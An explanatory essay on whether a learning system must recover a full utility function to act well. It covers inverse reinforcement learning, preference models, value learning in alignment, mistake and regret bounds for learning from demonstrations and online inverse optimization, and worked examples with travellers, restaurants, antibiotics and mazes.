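# Must an AI learn the full utility function to act well on a distribution?

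## What is the difference between learning decisions and learning a utility function?

A machine learning system can use examples of good decisions in two ways. It can learn to produce similar decisions, or it can work out a utility function, which scores each possible outcome by how good it is, and then look for the action whose outcome scores highest. For example, a chess program can learn to copy the moves of strong players, or it can learn to score positions and pick the move that leads to the best one.

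The difference matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, because nobody can write down in full what people want. Developers have to learn it from data, mostly records of people's choices and judgements. They train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in both ways. Some fit a separate scoring model to people's judgements and then train the language model to earn high scores, while others train the language model on the judgements directly. A complete utility function would cover every possible situation, but a system only ever meets some of them. We need both mathematics and experiments to work out how much of the function the system needs for those situations and what happens when it meets others.

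### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from statistics. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) describes learning with three components. A generator draws situations at random from a fixed distribution, which specifies how often each situation comes up and is unknown to the learner. A supervisor gives a response to each situation. A learning machine, which can represent some set of functions, uses a finite training sample to pick the function that best predicts the supervisor's responses. The machine succeeds if its expected loss is low. Expected loss is the average penalty for the machine's errors over the whole distribution, so errors on common situations count more than errors on rare ones.

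A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. For a language model the situation is the user's prompt and the policy is the probability of each answer the model might give. A utility function scores how good an action or outcome is; people in machine learning usually call it a reward function. Regret is the utility lost by acting on the learned policy instead of the best one. If U(x, a) is the utility of action a in situation x, π is the learned policy and π* the best policy, then

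regret(π) = average over x from D of [ U(x, π*(x)) − U(x, π(x)) ]

where D is the distribution. Vapnik's theory has a close relative of this quantity, the gap between the expected loss of the chosen function and the lowest loss that any function in the machine's set could reach. The important part of the formula is the averaging. A policy can have zero regret on D and still choose terribly in situations that D never contains.

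### Answers, rules and utilities

A learner's narrowest goal is to get the particular cases at hand right. For example, someone who has sorted a hundred old letters into two piles and has fifty left needs only fifty labels. A decision rule is more general because it also covers letters that haven't arrived yet. A utility function is more general still because it specifies how much better one option is than another, so it still guides choices when someone adds an option or changes what the options lead to.

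A utility function determines a decision rule, provided the computer can find the highest-scoring action, and the decision rule determines the answers. But the rule doesn't determine the utility function, because many utility functions lead to the same rule. In the extreme case, a utility function gives every outcome a score of zero, which makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour could rule that function out.

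"Transductive" has a strict sense and looser ones. In the strict sense, a transductive learner predicts the answers for known test cases without inferring a general rule. *Non-Inductive Approaches for Learning with Sparse Data* (Cherkassky, 2007) contrasts this with induction, where the learner must be ready for all possible inputs. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more loosely. It describes two neural networks trained on puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out which grid belongs with a new one. One network wrote a Python program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and the program then produced the answer. The other network produced the answer grid directly, which the paper calls transduction. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that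 year's ARC competition, uses the word the same way. But the second network accepts any new puzzle, so it embodies a general rule, though not one anyone can read, and is not transductive in the strict sense. An even looser use of "transductive" covers any learner that gets its decisions from labelled samples without a utility function, but "direct method" is a clearer name for that.

The ARC experiment did not involve utility functions, but it shows that the choice of training target affects which problems a network solves. Both networks started from the same language model and trained on the same problems, yet each failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. In one comparison on 400 test puzzles, the program writer solved about 19%, the direct network about 15%, and a combination of the two 26.5%. Programs did better on puzzles that called for exact computation, and direct prediction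 did better on those that depended on a fuzzier visual concept.

### A traveller and some offers

A traveller values an hour at $30. A learner does not know this figure and can only observe how the traveller responds to offers of a shorter journey. The training data contain two kinds of offer, both of which save two hours. The traveller accepts the kind that costs $20, because two hours are worth $60, and declines the kind that costs $200.

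Suppose the learner assumes that the utility of an offer is v·h − p, where v is the value of an hour, h the hours saved and p the price. The first choice implies that 2v is more than 20, so v is above $10. The second implies that 2v is less than 200, so v is below $100. Every hourly value between $10 and $100 gives the right decision on both offers, and more offers of the same two kinds would not narrow the range. The learner does not need a narrower range, because it has zero regret on this distribution whether it settles on $11 or $99.

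The traveller is then offered two hours for $100, which should be accepted only if the traveller values an hour at more than $50. A learner that inferred $60 an hour values the two hours at $120 and accepts, so the traveller pays $100 for time worth $60 and loses $40 in utility. A learner that inferred $45 is also wrong, by $15, but it declines and loses nothing. The first learner's average regret is 40 cents an offer if one offer in a hundred is of this new kind, and $40 if all of them are.

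A method that learns decisions directly does no better on this offer. Such a method might learn a price above which to decline. The training data allow any cutoff between $20 and $200, and the correct one is $60. A learner that chooses the midpoint, $110, makes the same mistake at the same cost.

Learning a utility function can help when new offers save a different amount of time from those in training. If an offer saves five hours for $120 and the traveller values that time at $150, accepting gains $30. Any learner with an hourly value above $24 will accept. A direct learner that uses only prices will decline, even with the correct cutoff of $60 for two hours. But the utility learner's advantage depends on its formula's assumption that five hours are worth two and a half times as much as two. The data can't support that assumption, because every training offer saved exactly two hours. If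 the traveller was hurrying to catch a particular ferry, the third, fourth and fifth hours might be worth very little, and the formula would overestimate the value of the offer.

The same problem is clearer with an attribute that never varied in training. The utility might also include a term w·c, where c is the number of times the traveller has to change trains. If no training offer involved a change, w was always multiplied by zero, so weights of −$50, $0 and +$1,000 fit the data equally well. If the traveller would pay $50 to avoid a change, the familiar offer of two hours for $20 becomes a bad deal when it includes one (60 − 20 − 50 = −10), but a learner with w = 0 will accept it.

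De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the general difficulty the value generalization problem. People care about far more than their behavior shows. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to demonstrate it. A learned function may agree with a person's values on everything the person has shown and leave the rest open, and this gap matters more as a system becomes able to affect more outcomes. De Font-Reaulx is optimistic about closing it because a person's values are related to one another. Someone who gets a flu shot probably wants to avoid the flu, and anyone who values health will object to the scorpion. In the traveller's case, a known dislike of missed connections would be some evidence about w. But a bare utility function records only that one outcome ranks above another,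 not why, so the learner would need a richer model of the person.

### When choices are noisy

The traveller so far has never made a mistake. Real people do, and they disagree with each other, so researchers need a model of how choices relate to utilities. For language models the usual raw material is preference data, records of which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. The usual model is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

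P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function. When the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. The chance depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it, and no number of comparisons between the two answers could reveal that amount.

The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, a model of imperfect choice that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common one in machine learning and alignment. In this model, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliable the chooser is. Choices are random when β is zero, and the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1 as β grows. With two options,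 and reward standing for β times utility, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Oddly enough, noise can help a learner. Give the traveller a β of 0.05 per dollar. The $20 offer is worth $40 more than declining it, which makes a lead of 2, so the traveller accepts 88% of the time. The $200 offer is $140 worse than declining, a lead of −7, and the traveller accepts about once in 1,100 times. A learner that has seen these frequencies can work backwards to the leads:

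β(2v − 20) = 2

β(2v − 200) = −7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 180β = 9, so β is 0.05 and v is $30. The same two offers that left a range of $90 now determine the hourly value exactly, and therefore the answer to the $100 offer.

Inferring the hourly value this way takes a great many repetitions, because the $200 offer is so rarely accepted. It also requires complete trust in the shape of the curve, since a different model of error would turn the same frequencies into a different hourly value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give reasons to doubt that shape. People's departures from the best choice are partly systematic, as when the framing of an offer sways them or a loss weighs more than an equal gain, and other models of noisy choice are about as plausible as this one. So some of what a learner appears to discover about utility may come from its assumptions about mistakes.

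### Which to learn

The classic advice in favour of the narrower target comes from Vapnik's *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999), which tells anyone with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Its example is a rule for telling apart two groups of measurements, each of which follows a bell-shaped distribution in n dimensions. The general route is to estimate both distributions in full and derive the rule from them. That produces a quadratic rule with n(n + 3)/2 coefficients, and it needs very accurate estimates of how the measurements vary together, because the rule uses the inverses of those estimates. With 256 measurements per case, the quadratic rule has 33,152 coefficients, while a linear rule has about 256. Vapnik reports that in high dimensions the linear rule is the one that tends to work, even though the quadratic rule is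 better in theory whenever the two groups vary in different ways.

Cherkassky calls this advice the "Keep-It-Direct" principle and connects it to a distinction between imitating a system and identifying it. Imitating a system means trying to keep errors small on average over the cases that come up, while identifying it means matching the true function everywhere, including where no cases fall. As the number of dimensions rises, identification can require an impractical amount of data, though good predictions may still be possible. In the traveller example, a learner that accepts any value between $10 and $100 is imitating, while one that must find the exact value of $30 is identifying.

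Vapnik was writing about probability distributions, not utilities. The principle carries over fairly naturally, since a utility function determines the decisions but can't be recovered from them. However, Vapnik grants that estimating distributions is a universal problem, meaning that solving it makes it possible to solve various others. If there will be many others, solving the general problem first may be worthwhile.

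Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made roughly this case for learning rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which took up the problem of recovering a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They call the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The Gradient gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers how much weight to give to different features of driving. Given the right weights, standard methods can find a policy without the car needing to know exactly how the humans drove. The advantage is easiest to see when conditions change. Braking at a distance that suits dry roads fails on ice, even though the goal of not hitting the car in front stays the same.

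The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because Vapnik assumes that the test cases come from the same fixed distribution as the training cases, and transferability only matters if they might not. The harder problem for Ng and Russell's claim is that the right reward function is the one that transfers, and behaviour alone doesn't determine which one is right. Their own paper begins by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

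Alignment researchers have had a version of this argument with higher stakes. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) describes a proposal to learn an explicit utility function for what humans care about from their behaviour, and to have an AI maximise it. The proposal is ambitious because an AI that has learned what people want might get them more of it than they could get for themselves, while one that imitates people can at best match them. Shah presents it only as a way to define the behaviour we would want, and assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to put a person in any simulated environment with false memories and watch what they do. Without those assumptions, the AI might act on the utility function before it had finished learning it, or meet situations in which the learned function was no longer valid. Shah doubts the proposal even with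 them, and says in the discussion below the essay that researchers probably shouldn't aim for it.

The best-known alternative to learning a utility function is the act-based agent, which does what its user would want it to do now. *Act based agents*, an Arbital essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, lists three kinds: agents that take the action the user would most approve of, agents that do what the user would tell them to do, and "narrow value learners", which take the action the user would prefer them to take. Christiano's main argument is that such agents tolerate error. Even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that a user would not approve of being killed, and an agent with a somewhat wrong idea of its user will still ask what to do and avoid manipulation, which gives the user a chance to correct it. A maximiser with a somewhat wrong utility function lacks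 this protection. The drawback, which Christiano acknowledges, is that an act-based agent has only as much foresight as its user.

Jessica Taylor, another researcher who favoured the act-based approach, added that a prediction of what a person will do or say next can be checked against what happens. She argued that there is no comparable test of whether a system has the right concept of what is good for the long run.

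An act-based agent need not use a direct method, since a narrow value learner still learns preferences, though only about the next action. In Christiano's chess example, a player may prefer to castle, to keep the bishop, to win the game, to bring credit to a research team or to have a fulfilling life, and it is unclear where in that series narrow preferences end and broad ones begin. A reward model that scores a chatbot's answers is a learned utility function, but it is near the narrow end and far from the utility function that ambitious value learning is meant to produce.

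There may also be no complete utility function to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often have no settled ranking of their options, that they construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice, and that some values have no common scale. They think reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They extend the criticism to direct methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model but still assumes that a reward function describes people's preferences well. If they are right, the traveller may have no exact price for an hour until they have to decide on an offer. Part of the range between $10 and $100 would then come from the traveller's own unsettled preferences, and no further data could remove it.

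## Can a learner act well without working out the utility function?

In several settings, a learner can provably act almost as well as the person it learns from without finding out that person's utility function. In these proofs, the learner makes sure that it does well under every function that could be the true one, so it doesn't need to identify the true one. Someone still has to choose the set of candidate functions that the learner starts from.

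### Matching an expert's averages

An early result comes from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning* (2004). They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, the features might include speed and the distance to the car in front. If w lists the unknown weights and μ lists a policy's average features, then the policy's value, meaning its average reward, is w·μ. Suppose the learner finds a policy whose averages μ_L are close to the expert's averages μ_E. Then

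|w·μ_L − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_L − μ_E‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If the weights have length at most 1, the gap in value can't exceed the distance between the two lists of averages. For example, if the expert averages 0.70 on one feature and 0.20 on another, and the learner averages 0.68 and 0.23, the distance is √(0.02² + 0.03²), or about 0.036. The learner's value is within 0.036 of the expert's whatever the expert's weights are, so the learner has no need to work them out.

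*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes in general terms how a learner can find such a policy. The learner looks for a reward function that best separates the expert from its own current policy, works out a new policy based on that function, and repeats. These functions only help the learner find weaknesses in its policy. None of them has to be the expert's own reward function, or even explain the expert's behaviour.

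Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning* (2007) kept the loop but gave each feature a weight, which the learner multiplies up or down depending on how its policy compares with the expert's on that feature. Joshi and colleagues believe the method can be adapted to any finite list of N candidate reward functions, with a shortfall that shrinks like √(log N / m) as the number of demonstrations m grows.

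Feature matching covers only what the features measure. If expert drivers give cyclists plenty of room but no feature records it, a learner can match every feature average and still drive too close to cyclists.

### Learning from correct answers

Joshi and colleagues study a simpler situation, in which the learner gives one answer to a question and the interaction ends. Many questions have an enormous number of correct answers, since people can write the same proof in millions of ways. The training data contain one correct answer to each question. A hidden reward function gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. The learner must give a correct answer to new questions from the same distribution, but it doesn't have to be the answer the demonstrator would have given. Joshi and colleagues argue that developers face this problem in supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a language model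 trains on example answers.

Maximum likelihood, the standard approach, picks the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. It works well if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known class of policies. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward function belongs to a known finite class R, and make no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

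If the demonstrator is always right, assuming a small class of reward functions is weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Any small class of policies can be turned into an equally small class of reward functions, each accepting exactly the answers that one of the policies might give. The reverse doesn't work, because a demonstrator can choose among correct answers in infinitely many ways. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, a learner needs no data to act perfectly, but with infinitely many questions, no amount of data would let it reproduce the demonstrator's habits.

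Maximum likelihood can fail with as few as two candidate reward functions. Suppose every question can be answered 0 or 1. Only 0 is correct under one function, r₀, while both answers are correct under the other, r₀₁. The true function is r₀, so every demonstration is a 0. But the demonstrations fit r₀₁ equally well, because a demonstrator who may give either answer could always give 0. A learner that maximises likelihood over all the policies that either function permits will answer 0 on questions it has seen, but it may answer 1 on new ones. Joshi and colleagues prove that for any number of demonstrations, there is a distribution with so many questions that nearly every test question is new, and a maximum-likelihood policy can then be wrong nearly every time.

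Maximum likelihood can still choose the wrong reward function if each function is allowed only one policy, which picks uniformly at random among all the answers the function accepts. This restriction fixes the example, since the policy for r₀ gives the 0s a probability of 1 and the policy for r₀₁ gives them only 1/2. But suppose that a question has 20 possible answers, the true function accepts 11 of them, another candidate function accepts 10, and only one answer is on both lists. If the demonstrator always gives the shared answer, the other candidate's policy gives it a probability of 1/10 and the true function's policy gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the wrong function, however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting policy is right one time in ten.

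The examples show that a small class of reward functions isn't enough to guarantee that maximum likelihood will work, but neither example realistically describes a language model. A language model's answers to different questions depend on the same parameters, so a thousand 0s in training would probably make it answer 0 to the next question too.

### A rule that never learns whether it was right

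Joshi and colleagues' own rule succeeds with any finite class. It works as follows.

1. Give every reward function in R a weight of 1.
2. When a question arrives, add up the weights of the functions that accept each possible answer, and give the answer with the highest total.
3. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set the weight of every function that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every function that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own. Leave the other weights alone and go back to step 2.

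In step 4, the learner doubles the weight of the functions under which its answer is wrong. It does this even though it can't tell whether the answer was wrong, since there may be correct answers other than the one demonstrated.

Take a guest at a restaurant and four candidate reward functions. According to these, the guest is happy with any dish under $10, any hot dish, any vegetarian dish or any vegan dish. The guest is in fact vegan. The first menu offers a hot cheese pizza for $8 and a cold bean salad for $12. Three of the functions accept the pizza and two accept the salad, so the learner recommends the pizza, which is a mistake. The guest eats the salad, and the weights change:

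| The guest is happy with | Accepts pizza | Accepts salad | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any dish under $10 | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| any hot dish | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| any vegetarian dish | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| any vegan dish | no | yes | 1 | 2 |

The learner can't detect its mistake, since a vegetarian who would have enjoyed the pizza might also have eaten the salad. The next menu has chicken soup, a cheese omelette and a lentil curry. The omelette gets a total weight of 1 and the curry gets 3, so the learner recommends the curry. The guest eats it and no weights change. The same thing happens on every later menu that includes a vegan dish, so the learner makes no more mistakes. It never determines whether the guest is vegan or only vegetarian, because a vegan never eats anything that a vegetarian would refuse.

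The proof that mistakes are limited takes only a few lines. In any round, let a be the total weight of the functions that accept the demonstrated answer and reject the learner's, and let b be the total weight of those that accept the learner's answer and reject the demonstrated one. Functions that accept both answers add equally to both totals, so b is at least as large as a, or the learner would have preferred the demonstrated answer. Doubling adds a to the total weight and deletion removes at least b. The total therefore never rises above its starting value, which is |R|, the number of functions in the class. (In the restaurant a was 1 and b was 2, and the total fell from 4 to 3.) The true function accepts every demonstration, so it never loses weight, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes,

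2^M ≤ |R|, so M ≤ log₂ |R|

With four functions, the learner makes at most two mistakes. It can make both with a guest who is happy only with hot food, if ties go badly. The learner might offer the bean salad when the guest wants an $8 chicken soup, and then a cold $8 chicken sandwich when the guest wants a $15 steak. After these two mistakes, the hot-food function has the entire weight of 4.

With a million functions, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, regardless of how many questions arrive or in what order. The limit is this low because of the doubling. A simple majority vote among the functions that fit the demonstrations can make |R| − 1 mistakes, and Joshi and colleagues construct classes on which it makes nearly half that many.

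The learner goes through m demonstrations once and saves its policy at each step. It then answers each new question from the training distribution with a randomly chosen saved policy. If the demonstrations are correct, then with high probability the share of wrong answers is at most about a constant times log |R| / m.

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and a rule that deletes a function after one bad demonstration could delete the true one. Joshi and colleagues therefore give a softer version, for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, which shrinks or raises each weight by an amount that depends on how far short of the best answer the function rates the demonstration and the learner's answer. The learner's total shortfall from the best possible answers is then at most

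(1 + 2γ) × (the demonstrator's total shortfall) + log |R| / γ

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights change. A poor demonstrator therefore still makes for a poor learner, but a few slips do little harm.

Joshi and colleagues quote Vapnik's advice against solving needlessly general problems. They see copying the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers and recovering the reward function as two such problems. Demonstrations alone may not be enough to do either, even when they are enough to learn to act well.

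The drawback is computation, because a straightforward version of the rule stores a weight for every function in R. If a reward function has ten parameters of 32 bits each, the learner makes at most 320 mistakes but needs up to 2^320 weights, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Joshi and colleagues hope for workable approximations and leave open whether these would beat ordinary fine-tuning. R must also contain the true function, or at least one under which the demonstrations are nearly as good as possible.

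### Hidden weights and changing menus

When the weights in a utility function can take any value, the class is infinite, so the limit of log₂ |R| mistakes is useless. Researchers have a separate theory for the most important such problem, online inverse linear optimization, in which utility is a weighted sum of known attributes. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, illustrate it with a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which treatment the senior doctor chooses.

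Each treatment is a list x of d numbers, one for each attribute, such as how well it works or how long recovery takes. The doctor's utility is ⟨w\*, x⟩, which means w\*₁x₁ + … + w\*_d x_d, and the resident never sees the weights w\*. In round t the learner sees a menu, recommends an item x̂_t, and then sees the doctor's choice x_t, which is the best item on the menu under w\*. The regret after T rounds is

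R_T = sum over t from 1 to T of ⟨w\*, x_t − x̂_t⟩

R_T is the running total of utility lost, not an average over a distribution, and the learner is never told its size. To fix the scale, researchers require w\* and every item to have length at most 1, so the learner can lose at most 2 in a single round. They also let an adversary choose the menus after seeing everything the learner has done. A bound on R_T therefore holds for any sequence of menus, including one in which the kind of menu changes halfway through.

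Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) proved in *Contextual Inverse Optimization* that a natural strategy, acting on a weight vector that fits all the choices so far, can lose a fixed amount in every round, even if the learner always picks the most central such vector. In their example, there are three attributes, and the agent wants to keep their weighted sum low. The true weights are about 0.71, 0.71 and 0, but the learner's central estimate starts at 1, 0 and 0. In each round, the learner can either do nothing or take an option that adds almost a full unit of the second attribute and removes a tiny amount of the first.

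The learner estimates that the second attribute is harmless, so it takes the option to remove the sliver. The agent does nothing. The learner has lost about 0.7 and can infer only that the second attribute is at least slightly harmful, so it raises its estimate of the harm by that small amount. The next option removes a slightly bigger sliver, so it looks attractive again. If the slivers are small enough, the adversary can continue for any number of rounds fixed in advance, and the loss never falls below about 0.3 a round.

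The adversary's trick depends on the third attribute. With only two attributes, the central vector would lie in the middle of the remaining range, and a mistake that caused a large loss would rule out half of it. With three, the vectors that fit the data spread widely along the third attribute, and the most central of them lies at the edge of the range for the second, so each mistake rules out almost nothing. Besbes and colleagues solved this by having the learner act on the centre of a rounder region that contains all the consistent vectors. That centre is well inside the region, so the adversary can't cause a large loss while revealing almost no information. They showed that regret is at most a constant times d⁴ ln T, written O(d⁴ ln T).

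### How small can the total loss be?

By January 2025, the best practical bound was O(d ln T), from *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025). An earlier method by Sreenivas Gollapudi and colleagues had the same bound, but it slowed down as rounds accumulated. Under this bound, the average loss per round goes to zero, but the total loss may still grow forever. It remained an open question whether the total could stay finite without a bound exponential in d.

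In *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (August 2026), Dewasurendra extended Joshi and colleagues' rule to show that a learner can act well without working out the utility function. The obvious way to apply that rule to an infinite class is to lay a grid over the possible weight vectors and treat the grid points as the candidates. A coarse grid leaves a small error in every round, and these errors add up, while a fine grid has more points and so allows more mistakes. The best compromise still gives a total error of about d ln T.

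Dewasurendra uses many grids at once. Each grid point counts as a vote for every item whose rating at that point is close enough to the best, with a stricter threshold on finer grids, and the method combines the votes from all the grids. If the largest possible loss is scaled to 1, the number of rounds with a loss above 2^−j is at most log₂ N_j + j, where N_j is the number of points on the j-th grid. Large losses are rare because the coarse grids have few points, and although smaller losses can be more frequent, they shrink faster than their number grows, so the total loss is finite.

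For weights and items of length at most 1, this total is at most about 9.2d + 6. The learner doesn't need even a provisional estimate of the utility function, because the item that wins the vote may not be the best under any single weight vector. But the number of points grows like T to a power proportional to d, so the method is impractical except in special cases.

In September, Cai and colleagues obtained a bound of the same order with a fast method. Cogentic, an AI system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result with no human help beyond the initial prompt. The learner keeps an estimate p of the weights and recommends the best item under p. If the doctor chooses a different item, let v be the direction from the learner's item to the doctor's. Moving along v can't lower the value under the doctor's weights or raise it under p, so the learner shifts p along v. It takes longer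 steps in directions it has rarely moved in before.

The proof is a kind of budget. Let r be the extent to which w\* favours direction v more than p does, which is at least half the utility lost in that round. Let D be the distance from p to w\*, on a scale that stretches familiar directions, and let s measure how unfamiliar v is. With a fixed step size α, each round satisfies

new D² ≤ old D² − αr + α²s²

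A large loss moves p closer to w\*, but the step also adds α²s² to D². Since D² can't fall below zero, the starting distance and the sum of these added terms limit the total loss. With one attribute and a plain update, s² shrinks like 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like ln T. With Cai and colleagues' update, s² shrinks like 1/t² instead, so the sum stays bounded. With d attributes, the regret is at most 12√3·d, or about 21d, for every T.

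Later that month, Sakaue (2026) reduced the dependence on d to √d in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*. The learner compares the items in pairs and picks among them at random, without estimating the weights first. Its expected regret is at most 2^21·√d, a bound that improves on 21d only when there are more than about ten billion attributes. Sakaue had no proof that the method runs in a reasonable time.

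Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, removed both problems in October. They started from Cai and colleagues' method, in which the learner becomes more cautious about a direction each time it moves that way. This caution never wears off, so the method has to add it in small amounts, which slows learning. In the new version, the learner drops the caution from an earlier round once its estimate has moved far enough along that round's direction. The regret is then at most 12.75√d, and the computing time grows only polynomially with d and T.

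No learner can do much better than that. Suppose each weight is either +1/√d or −1/√d, with the sign chosen by coin toss, and in round i the learner chooses between one unit of attribute i and minus one unit. Earlier rounds give no information about the new attribute's weight, so any learner chooses wrongly half the time on average. Each wrong choice loses 2/√d, so the expected loss over d rounds is √d.

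| Result | Bound on total regret | With 100 attributes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaue and colleagues, January 2025 | O(d ln T) | grows with T | total loss may never stop growing |
| Dewasurendra, August 2026 | about 9.2d + 6 | 923 | generally far too slow to run |
| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | 12√3·d | 2,079 | larger than necessary by a factor of order √d |
| Sakaue, September 2026 | 2^21·√d, in expectation | 21 million | enormous constant, no proof of reasonable speed |
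| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | 12.75√d | 128 | slower per round than Cai and colleagues' method |
| Lower limit for any learner | √d, in expectation | 10 | applies once T is at least d |

### How much of the function these learners find

Gupta and colleagues' learner always has an estimate of the weights, but their theorem guarantees only that the estimate stays within about 1.46 of w\*. This bound is weaker than the one the learner starts with, since its initial estimate of zero is within 1 of w\*. The guarantee about its choices, however, is within a constant factor of the best possible. The learner can choose well with a poor estimate because an error in the weights matters only when a menu arrives on which it changes the choice.

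Cai and colleagues also show that if the items on all the menus differ in only k independent ways, a variant of their method has a regret of at most 84k, however many attributes there are in total. The learner doesn't need to know k in advance. With 1,000 attributes and items that differ in only three independent ways, the limit is 252 instead of about 21,000. The learner never needs the parts of w\* that don't affect comparisons between these items, just as the traveller's dislike of changing trains made no difference while no offer involved a change.

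These results depend on assumptions about the agent as well as about the menus. The weights must stay the same throughout, and utility must be a weighted sum of attributes that the learner can see. Cai and colleagues' bound and Gupta and colleagues' bound both allow the agent to choose imperfectly, as long as its choice is never worse than the learner's recommendation by the agent's own standards. If its choices are sometimes worse, by a total of C over all the rounds, Cai and colleagues' method has a regret of O(d + C), provided that the learner knows an upper limit on C in advance. This covers occasional mistakes, but if people keep making the same kind of mistake, C grows with the number of rounds and so does the bound.

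For arbitrary menus, the learner also has to see the agent's choice after every round. Otherwise no bound can hold, because an adversary could keep repeating a menu that the learner gets wrong and the learner would never correct itself. If the menus come from a fixed distribution, the learner can stop watching after m rounds and act on one of its earlier estimates, chosen at random. With Gupta and colleagues' method, its expected loss on each new menu is then at most 12.75√d / m. A resident trained this way could work alone with a small average loss, as long as the mix of patients and treatments stayed the same.

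## Which takes less data to learn, the decisions or the utility function?

A learner can act well without finding the utility function, but learning that function may still take less data than learning the decisions directly. This depends largely on which of them is simpler. It also depends on whether the learner's model class, the set of functions it can represent, contains the true function. If it doesn't, the model class is called misspecified.

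### When the rule is simpler than the outcomes

Doctors treating a urinary tract infection must choose an antibiotic days before the laboratory can report which ones would work. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst et al., 2020) compared ways of learning this choice from the records of two Boston hospitals. The laboratory had tested each of the 15,806 samples against all four of the usual antibiotics, so the researchers knew which ones would have worked. Two of the four are broad-spectrum drugs, which are more likely to work, but doctors try to limit their use because overuse breeds resistance.

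The researchers wrote the utility function themselves. For a weight ω between 0 and 1,

utility of a drug = ω × (1 if it works, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × (0 if it is broad-spectrum, otherwise 1)

The learner therefore only had to learn which drugs would work for which patients. One indirect method predicted each drug's chance of working and chose the drug with the highest expected utility. A second indirect method set a cutoff for each drug's predicted chance and chose the least costly drug that passed. The direct method scored each drug with a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, without predicting its chance of working, and adjusted the weights so that drugs with high utility tended to score highest.

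All three methods trained on samples from 2007 to 2013. On 3,941 samples from the next three years, with settings that kept the use of broad-spectrum drugs no higher than the doctors', they did about equally well:

| | Drug did not work | Drug was broad-spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Indirect, highest expected utility | 9.0% | 28.2% |
| Indirect, cutoffs | 8.9% | 33.1% |
| Direct | 8.9% | 30.4% |

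With other settings, each method cut broad-spectrum use to about 1% and still chose fewer ineffective drugs than the doctors did. The choice between methods depended on convenience. If a hospital changes ω, it only has to redo a calculation with the expected-utility method, but it has to train a new policy with the direct method. The direct method can easily treat "leave it to the doctor" as a fifth option, while an indirect method would need a model of how doctors prescribe.

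Boominathan and colleagues then designed a problem to favor the direct method. There are three treatments, and the log-odds that treatment a works are X_a, one of the patient's characteristics, plus a long sum of squares and products of characteristics. The sum affects the patient's prospects, but it is the same for all three treatments, so the best rule is to pick the treatment with the largest X_a. The direct method came close to the best possible results with far fewer examples than the indirect one.

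The test was somewhat unfair to the indirect method because the linear model used for its predictions couldn't represent squares or products. A richer model could represent them, but with 20 characteristics it could have 17 squares and 190 products to learn, none of which would help it choose.

### When the goal is simpler than the route

In a maze, the utility function is simpler than the policy. If the maze has 400 cells and a reward for reaching the exit, the reward function depends only on the exit's location, which nine yes-or-no answers are enough to identify. A policy has to give the right move in each of the other 399 cells, and neighbouring cells may need opposite moves.

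In a maze with no loops, a learner that only copies the moves it has seen needs a demonstration from every dead end to see a move for every cell. A learner that has a map and assumes the demonstrator was heading for the exit only needs to see where one demonstration stops. It can then calculate all the other moves.

The second learner gets most of its information from the map. Without a map, it has to explore, which may take a long time but doesn't require more work from a person. Its advantage also depends on the distribution. If every run starts at the entrance, one demonstration is enough for the copier too, because it never reaches the cells off that route.

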